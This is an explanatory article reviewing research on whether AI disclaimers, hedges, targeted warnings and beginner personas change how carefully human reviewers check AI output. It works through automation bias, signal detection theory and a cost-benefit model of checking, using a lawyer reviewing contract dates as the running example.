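# How an AI's Self-Described Limitations Change How Closely Humans Check Its Work

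## What self-described limitations are, and what counts as checking

A self-described limitation is any statement, by an AI or in its name, that it may be wrong, unsure, weak or inexperienced. Examples include the standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes and the "I'm not certain" that opens many chatbot answers. People often read these statements while deciding whether to accept the AI's work. An admission of weakness might make them check the work more carefully, have no effect, or make them more lenient. Finding out which requires distinguishing between trust, acceptance and checking, because researchers have measured them in different experiments and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

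Suppose an AI system reads a company's 100 supplier contracts and lists each one's renewal date. A lawyer at the company is the reviewer, the person who decides whether to accept the AI's work. Only the introduction to the list changes throughout the example.

In the first version, a line under the list reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." This is a general warning, a notice that is the same for every answer the system gives. In the second version, the line reads "Dates are often wrong where a later amendment changed the original term." This is a targeted warning, which describes the kinds of case in which the system tends to fail. The third version has no notice, but the text next to contract 37 reads "probably 1 March, though the clause is ambiguous". This is a hedge, wording that marks one answer as uncertain. In the last version, the list opens with "I'm new to contracts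 and still learning, so please bear with me". This is claimed inexperience, a persona or introduction that presents the AI as a beginner.

The general warning and the beginner's introduction apply equally to all 100 dates. They might make the lawyer more careful or more forgiving, but they don't help with choosing which contract to open first. The targeted warning narrows the search to contracts with amendments. The hedge singles out one date, and it helps only if hedged dates are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

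*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies, which include examples of the first three types. One experiment showed medical students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Another added first-person or impersonal expressions of uncertainty to a search engine's medical answers, and a third gave people descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. None of the 18 studies introduced the AI as a beginner, so the evidence on claimed inexperience has to come from separate persona experiments.

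### Automation bias and complacency

People accepted bad advice from machines well before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing this comes from aviation. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who helped run one of the classic experiments, describes its scenario. A two-engine airliner takes off from a runway with birds at its far end. The fire handle for the left engine, engine 1, lights up briefly and goes out. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appears, and an electronic checklist automatically opens with steps for an engine 1 fire, including shutting the engine down. But the gauges on the center panel show that engine 1 deteriorates for a few moments and then recovers, while engine 2 is getting worse fast. The electronic aids show nothing about engine 2, so a crew that follows the checklist shuts down the better engine and has to fly back on the worse one.

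Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that 75% of pilots with the automated checklist followed it and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. In their account, the checklist called for shutting down an engine that was not on fire. The scenario Mosier describes is less simple, because engine 1 briefly had a real problem. That makes the crews' mistake easier to understand and the case more like reviewing AI work, where there is usually some reason to believe a wrong answer.

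Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported the experiment, which compared two electronic checklists with a paper one. They concluded that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information when it encourages them to read the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft. The percentages probably rest on very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe what looks like the same simulator experiment, with twelve crews from one airline and the same three types of checklist. If the crews were divided evenly, four crews used each checklist, so 75% means three crews and 25% means one. Groups this small can illustrate the effect but are far too small to establish its size.

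In a 1998 study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the name automation bias for errors of this sort. They described people as following an automated aid instead of searching for information themselves, using it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which people do what the aid wrongly directs, as the crews did with engine 1. It also produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. The lawyer makes an error of commission by entering a wrong date from the list, and an error of omission by never noticing a contract that the list left out. Hedges can also lead to errors of omission. If ten dates out of 100 carry a hedge, the lawyer may take the lack of a hedge on the other 90 as a sign that they are correct.

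Telling people that an aid is fallible does not reliably prevent either kind of error. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events on a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid was not completely reliable and could miss events or give faulty information, but that the other instruments were always accurate. The group had in effect received a general warning, and they could check the aid against those instruments on the same screen.

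On six occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed 3.92 of the six on average. Only one person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On another six occasions, the aid gave no prompt when an event occurred. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it.

Participants had also taken in the warning. They guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, below the true figure of 94%, but followed it anyway. No group used the aid without the warning, so the warning may have prevented some further errors. Overall, the aid helped, as the group with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the group without it.

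Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations of automation bias. One is that people follow the aid to save effort. The other is that they overtrust it and think it knows better than they do. The difference matters a good deal for self-described limitations because an admission of weakness affects trust. If overtrust is the cause, the admission addresses it directly, but a reviewer who is saving effort can agree that the machine is often wrong and still not check. Skitka's students, who followed an aid they believed to be wrong a fifth of the time, seem to fit the effort explanation better, though the wider record is less clear. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and others found in 2000 only a weak relation between commission errors and a belief that computers are superior, but in their earlier studies, where all the relevant information was easy to reach, that belief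 strongly predicted compliance.

Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak from a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, the user never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine, as when a lawyer accepts a date without opening the contract. In the strong form, the user is aware of that evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when a lawyer reads a different date in the contract but decides that the AI must have picked up something subtle. Someone who looks at the contradicting figure but fails to take it in falls between the two. Both forms require that the evidence be available to the user, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing on the panel contradicts it has made an error without showing automation bias.

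Complacency, which is related to automation bias, means monitoring an automated process too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias can occur without divided attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found it in single tasks such as reading electrocardiograms, so a lawyer whose only task is to check the AI's list could still show it.

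### Skepticism, verification and reliance

The aviation terms describe errors. Blanchard and colleagues name the steps that come before an error, which makes it possible to say where a self-described limitation has an effect or fails to. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is comparing the response with one or more other sources. It has two layers, attempting the comparison and finding the error, because a person can do the first without the second. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong.

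One of these can easily occur without another. The lawyer might read the general warning, think "some of these are probably wrong", and still enter all 100 dates without checking any, which is skepticism without verification. Or the lawyer might open contract 37, find the original term, miss the amendment on the last page and mark the date as correct, which is a failed attempt at verification. The lawyer could also think a date looks wrong and strike it out without opening the contract, which involves neither reliance nor verification.

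Readers can become skeptical because of something in the response itself, such as an implausible date or a hedge, or because they know, perhaps from a targeted warning, that a whole category of content is error-prone. A general warning fits neither case well because it identifies no feature of the answer and no category of content, although Blanchard and colleagues group it with the first. Readers do seem to need some cue before they question an answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on everyday communication in which people seldom asked whether a statement was true unless something triggered the question. A lawyer filling in a calendar is focused on finishing it and may not think to check the dates.

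Most experiments concentrate on the last step, reliance. In Blanchard and colleagues' table, all 18 studies are marked for reliance, six for verification and two for skepticism. A mark for skepticism or verification often means that the experimenters tried to influence it but did not measure it directly. When such a study finds that a warning reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, people may have rejected more answers without checking more.

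This scheme leaves out a fourth outcome, leniency. A lenient reviewer sees or suspects the same faults as before but passes more of the work, or rates it higher. For example, the lawyer finds that a date is two days off and lets it stand, reasoning that the system is still learning. In the results this looks like overreliance, because a wrong date went through, but the lawyer was skeptical, checked, and found the error. Neither more time for checking nor a better-placed hedge would help this reviewer.

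Many studies ask people how much they trust the AI, or how satisfied or confident they are. Such ratings cannot replace measurements of any of these outcomes. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people choosing a car reported a more satisfying experience with AI search than with ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. In another, adding explanations to the answers led people to rate them more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. The students in Skitka's study, by contrast, had a low opinion of the aid but a high rate of compliance with it.

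One problem with trust ratings is that they measure an attitude to the system as a whole, and experimenters usually collect them after the work is over. A lawyer's rating can fall even if the lawyer opens no extra contracts. It also doesn't show whether the lawyer missed an error or forgave it. Lawyers with low expectations might even grade generously, since a mediocre list looks decent to someone who expected a bad one. Blanchard and colleagues suggest looking instead at what people do, such as which sources they consult and which answers they revise.

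### Telling leniency from weaker checking

Suppose 20 of the 100 dates are wrong. An experimenter can arrange this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors. When the list comes with no self-described limitation, the lawyer rejects 14 of the 20 wrong dates (hits) and 8 of the 80 right ones (false alarms). The hit rate is therefore 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10.

Signal detection theory is a way of separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they call out one of them. It treats every date as giving the lawyer some amount of evidence of error, such as a clause that seems to clash with it. Wrong dates give more of this evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version both follow bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold is how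 much evidence the lawyer needs before rejecting a date, and its measure, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.70 becomes 0.524, and 0.10 becomes −1.282. For the lawyer, d′ is therefore 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81, and c is about 0.38. If c were zero, the lawyer would miss wrong dates and reject right ones at the same rate. A positive c means the lawyer leans toward accepting dates.

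Suppose the same list comes with a self-described limitation, and the lawyer catches only 10 of the 20 wrong dates instead of 14. The lawyer may have become more lenient or may be checking less well. A more lenient lawyer has a higher threshold and demands more evidence before rejecting any date, so false alarms also fall, from 8 to about 3, and d′ stays at 1.81. A lawyer who is checking less well has more trouble telling wrong dates from right ones, so false alarms can stay at 8 while hits fall, and d′ drops to about 1.28.

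| | Wrong dates rejected (of 20) | Right dates rejected (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-described limitation | 14 | 8 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 86 |
| Leniency | 10 | about 3 | 1.81 | 0.90 | about 87 |
| Weaker checking | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 82 |

Two of these columns, overall accuracy and c, can mislead. The lenient lawyer makes slightly more correct decisions than before, because five fewer false alarms outweigh four more missed errors. But if a missed renewal locks the company into another year of payments, the change does more harm than good, even though overall accuracy rises. Weaker checking also raises c, although the lawyer rejects correct dates as often as before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which shifts when the curves move closer together. A rise in c is therefore good evidence of leniency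 only where d′ has held steady.

At least one chatbot experiment has measured sensitivity and response bias separately. In that study, listed by Blanchard and colleagues, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz and varied the chatbot's politeness. Measuring the two separately takes a fair number of reviewers to do well, since for a single lawyer the difference between 8 false alarms and 3 could easily be luck.

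Skipping, a common kind of weaker checking, is also hard to identify from this arithmetic. Suppose the lawyer works as carefully as ever but opens only five in every seven contracts, chosen at random, and accepts the rest unread. Hits fall to 10 again. False alarms also fall, to about 6, because the lawyer can't wrongly reject a date without looking at it. The resulting d′ of about 1.47 lies between the values for the two patterns in the table, and with ordinary sample sizes an experimenter could mistake skipping for leniency. The surest way to tell them apart is to record which contracts the lawyer opened.

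## How the expected error rate sets the effort spent on checking

Opening a contract takes time, and most of the dates on the AI's list are right, so a lawyer who checks all 100 spends most of that time confirming correct dates. On the simplest account, reviewers weigh the time a check takes against the errors they expect to find. An AI's description of its limitations would then affect checking mainly by changing how many errors reviewers expect.

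### Weighing a check against its cost

Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that an answer is wrong. Let d be the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss if the error gets through, and k the cost of the check. A check only pays off if the answer is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it is worth making when

p · d · L > k

Suppose a wrong renewal date leads to 50 minutes of phone calls for the lawyer, and a check takes 4 minutes and finds 80% of errors. If p is the probability that a date is wrong, a check saves 40p minutes on average, which exceeds the 4 minutes it takes when p is above 0.10. A lawyer who thinks 5% of the dates are wrong expects each check to save 2 minutes, and so doesn't check. If a general warning raises that estimate to 15%, the expected saving rises to 6 minutes and the lawyer starts checking.

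A warning changes what the lawyer does only if it moves p across the 0.10 threshold. A warning that raises p from 0.01 to 0.08 makes the lawyer far more skeptical but doesn't lead to any more checking. So participants in an experiment may have read and believed a warning even if it had no effect on their checking.

A more accurate AI can leave more errors in the finished work. If 15 of the 100 dates are wrong and the lawyer checks them all, the lawyer catches about 12 errors and misses three. If only five are wrong and the lawyer, knowing this, checks none, all five remain. The lawyer still saves time, but a company that cares only about getting the dates right is worse off.

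Dell'Acqua (2022) derives this result for recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. After seeing the AI's assessment, a recruiter thinks a candidate is good with probability P. The recruiter can follow the AI or spend effort C to find out the truth. Following the AI goes wrong with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is smaller, so the effort is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C. This is the checking inequality with d and L both set to 1. A more precise AI pushes P toward 0 or 1 more often, so the recruiter investigates less. Accuracy is perfect with either a useless AI, because the recruiter always investigates, or a flawless one, but it is lower in between.

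Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, with a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which type they had. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time and effort on the résumés than those with better AI, and judged the candidates more accurately. Telling people that their AI is weaker is close to giving them a truthful general warning. But the weaker AI also gave worse recommendations, which recruiters could notice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the mistakes.

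### What else a self-description can change

So far the warning has changed only p, but it can also change the other terms. The table gives illustrative values for the lawyer.

| What the lawyer takes from the AI's introduction | p | d | L (minutes) | k (minutes) | Expected gain (minutes) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.80 | 50 | 4 | 2.0 | Skip |
| More dates are wrong | 0.15 | 0.80 | 50 | 4 | 6.0 | Check |
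| Errors come from later amendments, so look there | 0.05 | 0.95 | 50 | 2 | 2.4 | Check |
| More dates are wrong, but this is only a draft | 0.15 | 0.80 | 20 | 4 | 2.4 | Skip |

In the third row, the lawyer goes straight to the amendments, which makes a check quicker and more likely to catch an error. That is enough to justify checking even if the lawyer expects no more wrong dates than before. In the last row, the lawyer expects more errors but assumes that someone will go over the list again before anyone uses it. A modest introduction could therefore reduce checking while lowering the reviewer's opinion of the work.

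L is the reviewer's own loss, not the company's, so it also depends on who gets blamed for a missed error. "Check important information" might raise L by making the lawyer feel that any missed error will be the lawyer's fault. "I'm still learning" could lower it if the AI's inexperience would pass as an excuse. We can't tell from the inequality which of these happens. But because L can change, an experimenter who sees less checking after a modest introduction would need to ask reviewers how many errors they expected before concluding that they expected fewer.

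### Less checking when the AI is confident

Few experiments both vary p and record checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports one that does. In it, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements, drawn from a database built on Wikipedia, as true or false. Each statement appeared with a probability that it was true, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy.

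The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true, and they explained this to participants. The number on the screen was therefore a reliable guide to p. Someone who follows the AI will be wrong a fifth of the time when it gives a probability of 80%, and half the time when it gives 50%.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. The AI's confidence may not explain the whole gap, because statements that are easy for an AI may be easy for people too. A later round of 80,000 judgments addressed this by showing each new participant the AI's probability for some statements and only the overall share of true statements, about 65%, for others. Participants used an outside source for 63% of judgments when they saw the AI's probability,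 compared with 69% when they didn't, and their average time fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds.

The reduction was concentrated where the AI was confident:

| AI's probability that the statement was true | Change in time when people saw it | Change in use of outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 second | −2.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points |

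The middle row is the most interesting for self-described limitations. When the AI in effect admitted it didn't know, people did not check more than they did with no AI assessment. If anything, they used outside sources slightly less. The inequality can explain this. Without the AI, a participant who guessed "true" every time would be wrong about a third of the time. That was probably already enough to make a search worthwhile, so the AI's uncertainty could add few checks, although its confidence could still remove them.

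Participants also did not blindly accept the AI's assessments when they checked less. When the AI gave a statement more than a 69% or less than a 33% chance of being true, they would have scored better by copying its assessment. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements participants marked as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to give the AI its proper weight would have added only 0.1. Reduced effort did little harm by comparison, making participants' own judgment noticeably worse only on statements the AI rated as probably false.

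The researchers conclude from this that an organization should let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability. This policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. Hiding the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made almost no difference (74.7%). The researchers also estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. People would get 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5%, but they would add less than half a percentage point to the 86.4% that the AI scores alone.

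The policy depends on the adjusted probabilities. A chatbot's statements that it is unsure have usually not been adjusted this way, so an organization that used them to decide which cases to automate could choose the wrong ones.

### When checking or correcting takes more work

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) kept the AI's error rate roughly constant and varied other factors, including how hard its suggestions were to check. In five studies, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI gave no explanation, people could check its suggestion only by solving the maze themselves. As the mazes grew from 10 by 10 squares to 25 by 25, people accepted more wrong suggestions.

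Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so they could check the answer by following it. The line made no clear difference in the smaller mazes, but it reduced overreliance in 50 by 50 mazes, where solving the puzzle alone was hard work. Written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right", take far more effort to follow, and they were no better than no explanation. In a test with 15 people, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

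In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents than when it was one cent. Each person did half the mazes at each rate. All of these results are about how often people accepted wrong answers, so Blanchard and colleagues list the maze work under reliance, not verification. More checking is the natural explanation, but Vasconcelos and colleagues inferred it from the participants' answers.

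Mazes are easy to check because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the reverse pattern with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction. These reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. As the title suggests, this is probably because an explanation is little help to someone who doesn't know enough to see what is wrong with it.

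In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2,784-person experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), the chance of catching an error varied widely with its type. Online workers looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. If the lawyer's errors were as hard to spot as errors that broke the definitions, the break-even p would rise from 0.10 to about 0.26, and a warning that raised p to 0.15 would no longer make checking worthwhile.

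The experiment is better known for finding that workers missed more errors when they had to correct the ones they found. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group also marked fewer figures as incorrect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as evidence that people's preference for mental shortcuts leads to automation bias.

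That reading omits that workers who had to supply the right figure also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for workers' characteristics. Catching fewer errors and rejecting fewer correct figures, at about the same accuracy, suggests that these workers needed stronger doubts to reject a figure, more than that they checked less carefully. The extra work came only when they rejected an answer. If rejecting takes time r, a check is worth making only when p · d · (L − r) > k, so a slow rejection does discourage checking somewhat. With r at 10 minutes, the lawyer's break-even p rises from 0.10 to 0.125. But it also gives a reviewer who has checked an answer and doubts it a reason to let it pass.

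### Habit, suspicion and cost

The main rival to this account is that reviewers don't weigh anything. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) propose in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom analyze each recommendation and instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. A related idea is that people check an answer only when it looks odd.

Pure habit doesn't easily explain why people in the bonus study became more careful when a correct answer was worth more, or why the fact-checkers' effort varied from one statement to the next. Stakes also seem to matter across studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. But experts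 also find errors more easily, so this comparison can't separate the effect of L from that of d.

Beck and colleagues' workers spent 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, which suggests that oddness was not what triggered their checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people given no uncertainty display also checked right and wrong answers about equally, although some displays redirected their searches toward the wrong ones. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people said they check answers that "seem strange", but also that they check when the stakes are high. Oddness may well prompt some checks, but many AI errors look ordinary.

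The idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the expected error rate also fails to explain some results. The students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong directives, though they could have checked each one at a glance. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers whose first three AI figures were all wrong treated the next seven much as other workers did after three correct ones. A bonus for accuracy had no effect either.

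The theory can accommodate each of these results. The students were busy tracking a target, so even a glance took attention away from that task. The emissions workers may not have realized that the first three figures were wrong, and only the top 10% got the bonus, which was 75 pence. But nobody observes k directly, so the theory can explain any failure to check by assuming a high enough k. To break a habit, Buçinca and colleagues designed interventions that force people to stop and think, and Vasconcelos and colleagues treat even these as changes in the effort required.

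The most plausible reading is that reviewers follow rules of thumb, such as "look it up when the AI is unsure", and that stakes and effort influence which rules they adopt.

A general warning may lose its effect on a reviewer who does weigh costs. Suppose the lawyer gives the warning as much weight as ten dates already seen, of which 1.5 were wrong on average, so that p starts at 0.15. After six checks that find nothing, p falls to 1.5 in 16, or about 0.09, and the lawyer stops checking. If 15% of the dates really are wrong and each check finds 80% of errors, the first six checks will find nothing 46% of the time.

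## General warnings and warnings that name weak spots

A general warning leads to more checking only if the reviewer notices it, understands it, believes it applies to the answer, and acts on it. It can fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. Larger type would help a lawyer who never saw a warning under a list of dates, but not one who read it, agreed with it, and entered all 100 dates without checking them.

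### From noticing to acting

Researchers know least about whether people notice warnings, because most of them make their warnings hard to miss. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, put theirs on a separate screen. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had online participants summarize the instructions. A real chatbot's notice is usually a line of small type near the text box, so these experiments probably overstate how many people take it in. Even *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which specifically studied disclaimers, collected ratings from 52 people without recording whether they had read the disclaimer.

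Getting people to believe a general warning is less of an obstacle, since most already think that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 US adults by Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces public service advertising. In May 2025, 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Many asked questions that a general warning doesn't answer, including how to check an answer, how often the AI is wrong and "What categories are more reliable?"

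About 75% of those who gave a usable answer about checking (669 of 890) said they check AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. These answers are self-reported and came after several questions about AI mistakes, which may have made it awkward to admit to never checking. Only a quarter described comparing the output with another source. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know.

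Respondents also marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. Favorable marks outnumbered unfavorable ones by about 4 to 1 for "Verify the results", but only by 1.5 to 1 for a reminder that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell people how to check. That seems sensible, but the survey measured which words people like, and a warning they find annoying might still make them check. Google, where several of the researchers work, also has a commercial interest in notices that people like.

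Believing a warning often doesn't change how people act. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and others in which a message about AI's unreliability lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not significantly reduce how much particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning.

### Experiments with and without a warning

Vicente and Matute ran three experiments on whether a warning stops people from following wrong advice. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a mix of dark and light cells. The more common color determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI labeled 60 pictures and got 50 right. All ten errors were on pictures with one particular 60-to-40 mix of colors. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

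In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On the ten pictures that the AI got wrong, the "20% wrong" group made errors 13% of the time, the "80% correct" group 20%, and the group told nothing 29%. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing, and it appeared only in the later half of those pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasize the errors than the accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

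The second experiment, with 198 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The error rate on the critical pictures fell from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment used the same warning and added a group that worked without the AI. People who had read the warning made errors on 32% of the critical pictures, compared with 35% for those who hadn't and 4% for those working alone. Over all 60 pictures, both groups with the AI made about twice as many errors as the group without it.

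The warning may have helped people after the AI was turned off. The error rate on the same kind of picture was then 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for those who hadn't and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Only the 24% differed significantly from the 6%, which Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias. However, the direct test of the warning is the difference between 15% and 24%, which was not significant.

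Peters and Scharlau found that an added warning had a slightly negative effect. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real photographs. Each participant did the task alone on one day and with a simulated AI on another. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45% and then recovered. Everyone read that the AI was very good but could make errors. Half also read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, and that human intuition is a useful guide to possible errors.

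The AI's advice improved performance in both groups. Sensitivity, a measure of how well people told the two kinds of image apart, rose by 0.85 with the cautious instruction and 0.89 without it, and the margins of error overlap. People given the cautious instruction gained somewhat less from correct advice. They also lost a little less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They accepted 76.8% of the advice, compared with 77.8% in the other group, so the instruction hardly changed what people did.

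Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer under each piece of advice from GPT-4o. The disclaimer began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again.

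On the LSAT questions, people who disagreed with wrong advice switched to it 56% of the time without the disclaimer and 44% of the time with it. Switching to correct advice rose slightly, from 66% without the disclaimer to 71% with it. If a refusal to switch counts as a rejection, d′ for telling wrong advice from right rises from about 0.26 to 0.70. The disclaimer therefore seems to have improved people's judgment of the advice without making them reject more of it overall. But their final accuracy was not significantly better, and they spent about as long on the advice as people without the disclaimer. The bean estimates showed no comparable improvement. The LSAT result is encouraging, but there were a dozen comparisons for the disclaimer alone, so it may be due to chance.

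*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) found that the warning, which millions of people see, had no apparent effect on whether medical students changed their diagnoses. In the trial, 186 students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial measures willingness to take advice and can't show whether the warning helps people catch errors. Students who kept their diagnosis explained their disagreement somewhat more often with the warning (60% against 51%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

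*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favorable result. People judged the accuracy of genuine AI answers and of answers with minor or major hallucinations. A warning improved their detection of hallucinations without lowering their ratings of the genuine answers, but people who saw the warning still caught only about 32% of the minor hallucinations and 57% of the major ones.

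In the last experiment, from *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and half the participants learned its exact score before deciding whether to switch.

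With the worst AI, people who didn't know its score ended up about 5 percentage points less accurate than their own first guesses. People who knew the score lost no accuracy, because they switched answers less often. Their final accuracy was still no higher than the other group's (25% versus 26%), because their first guesses had been slightly worse.

| Experiment | People compared | What the warning added | Measure | Without | With |
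|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, first | 123 | "20% wrong" | Errors where the AI was wrong | 29% | 13% |
| Vicente and Matute, second | 198 | AI is not infallible | Errors where the AI was wrong | about 30% | 17% |
| Vicente and Matute, third | 165 | AI is not infallible | Errors where the AI was wrong | 35% | 32% |
| Peters and Scharlau | 131 | Stay cautious, use intuition | Gain in d′ from advice | 0.89 | 0.85 |
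| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | 199 | Remember to verify | Switches to wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Kıyak and colleagues | 186 | ChatGPT can make mistakes | Changed diagnoses | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, worst AI | 182 | The AI's score, 20% | Switches to the AI's guess | 22% | 14% |

All the measures in the table track participants' answers or their reliance on the AI. None of these experiments recorded participants comparing the AI's advice with another source, and Bo and colleagues asked their participants not to use one.

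### Why the results differ

One reason is that only some warnings contained new information. The best evidence comes from Bhattacharya and colleagues, who changed the AI's score but kept the wording the same. Participants typically expected the AI to get three of the five transcripts right. When they learned that it had got only one right, switching fell from 22% to 14%. When they learned that it had got the expected three right, switching barely changed (25% without the score, 23% with it).

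Most medical students already know that "ChatGPT can make mistakes." The students in Kıyak and colleagues' trial gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, so the warning had little overconfidence to correct. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, by contrast, people without the warning had read only that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and this one-sided introduction may explain some of the difference between the groups. Real products often have one-sided introductions too, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company's marketing can undo the skepticism that its disclaimer is supposed to create.

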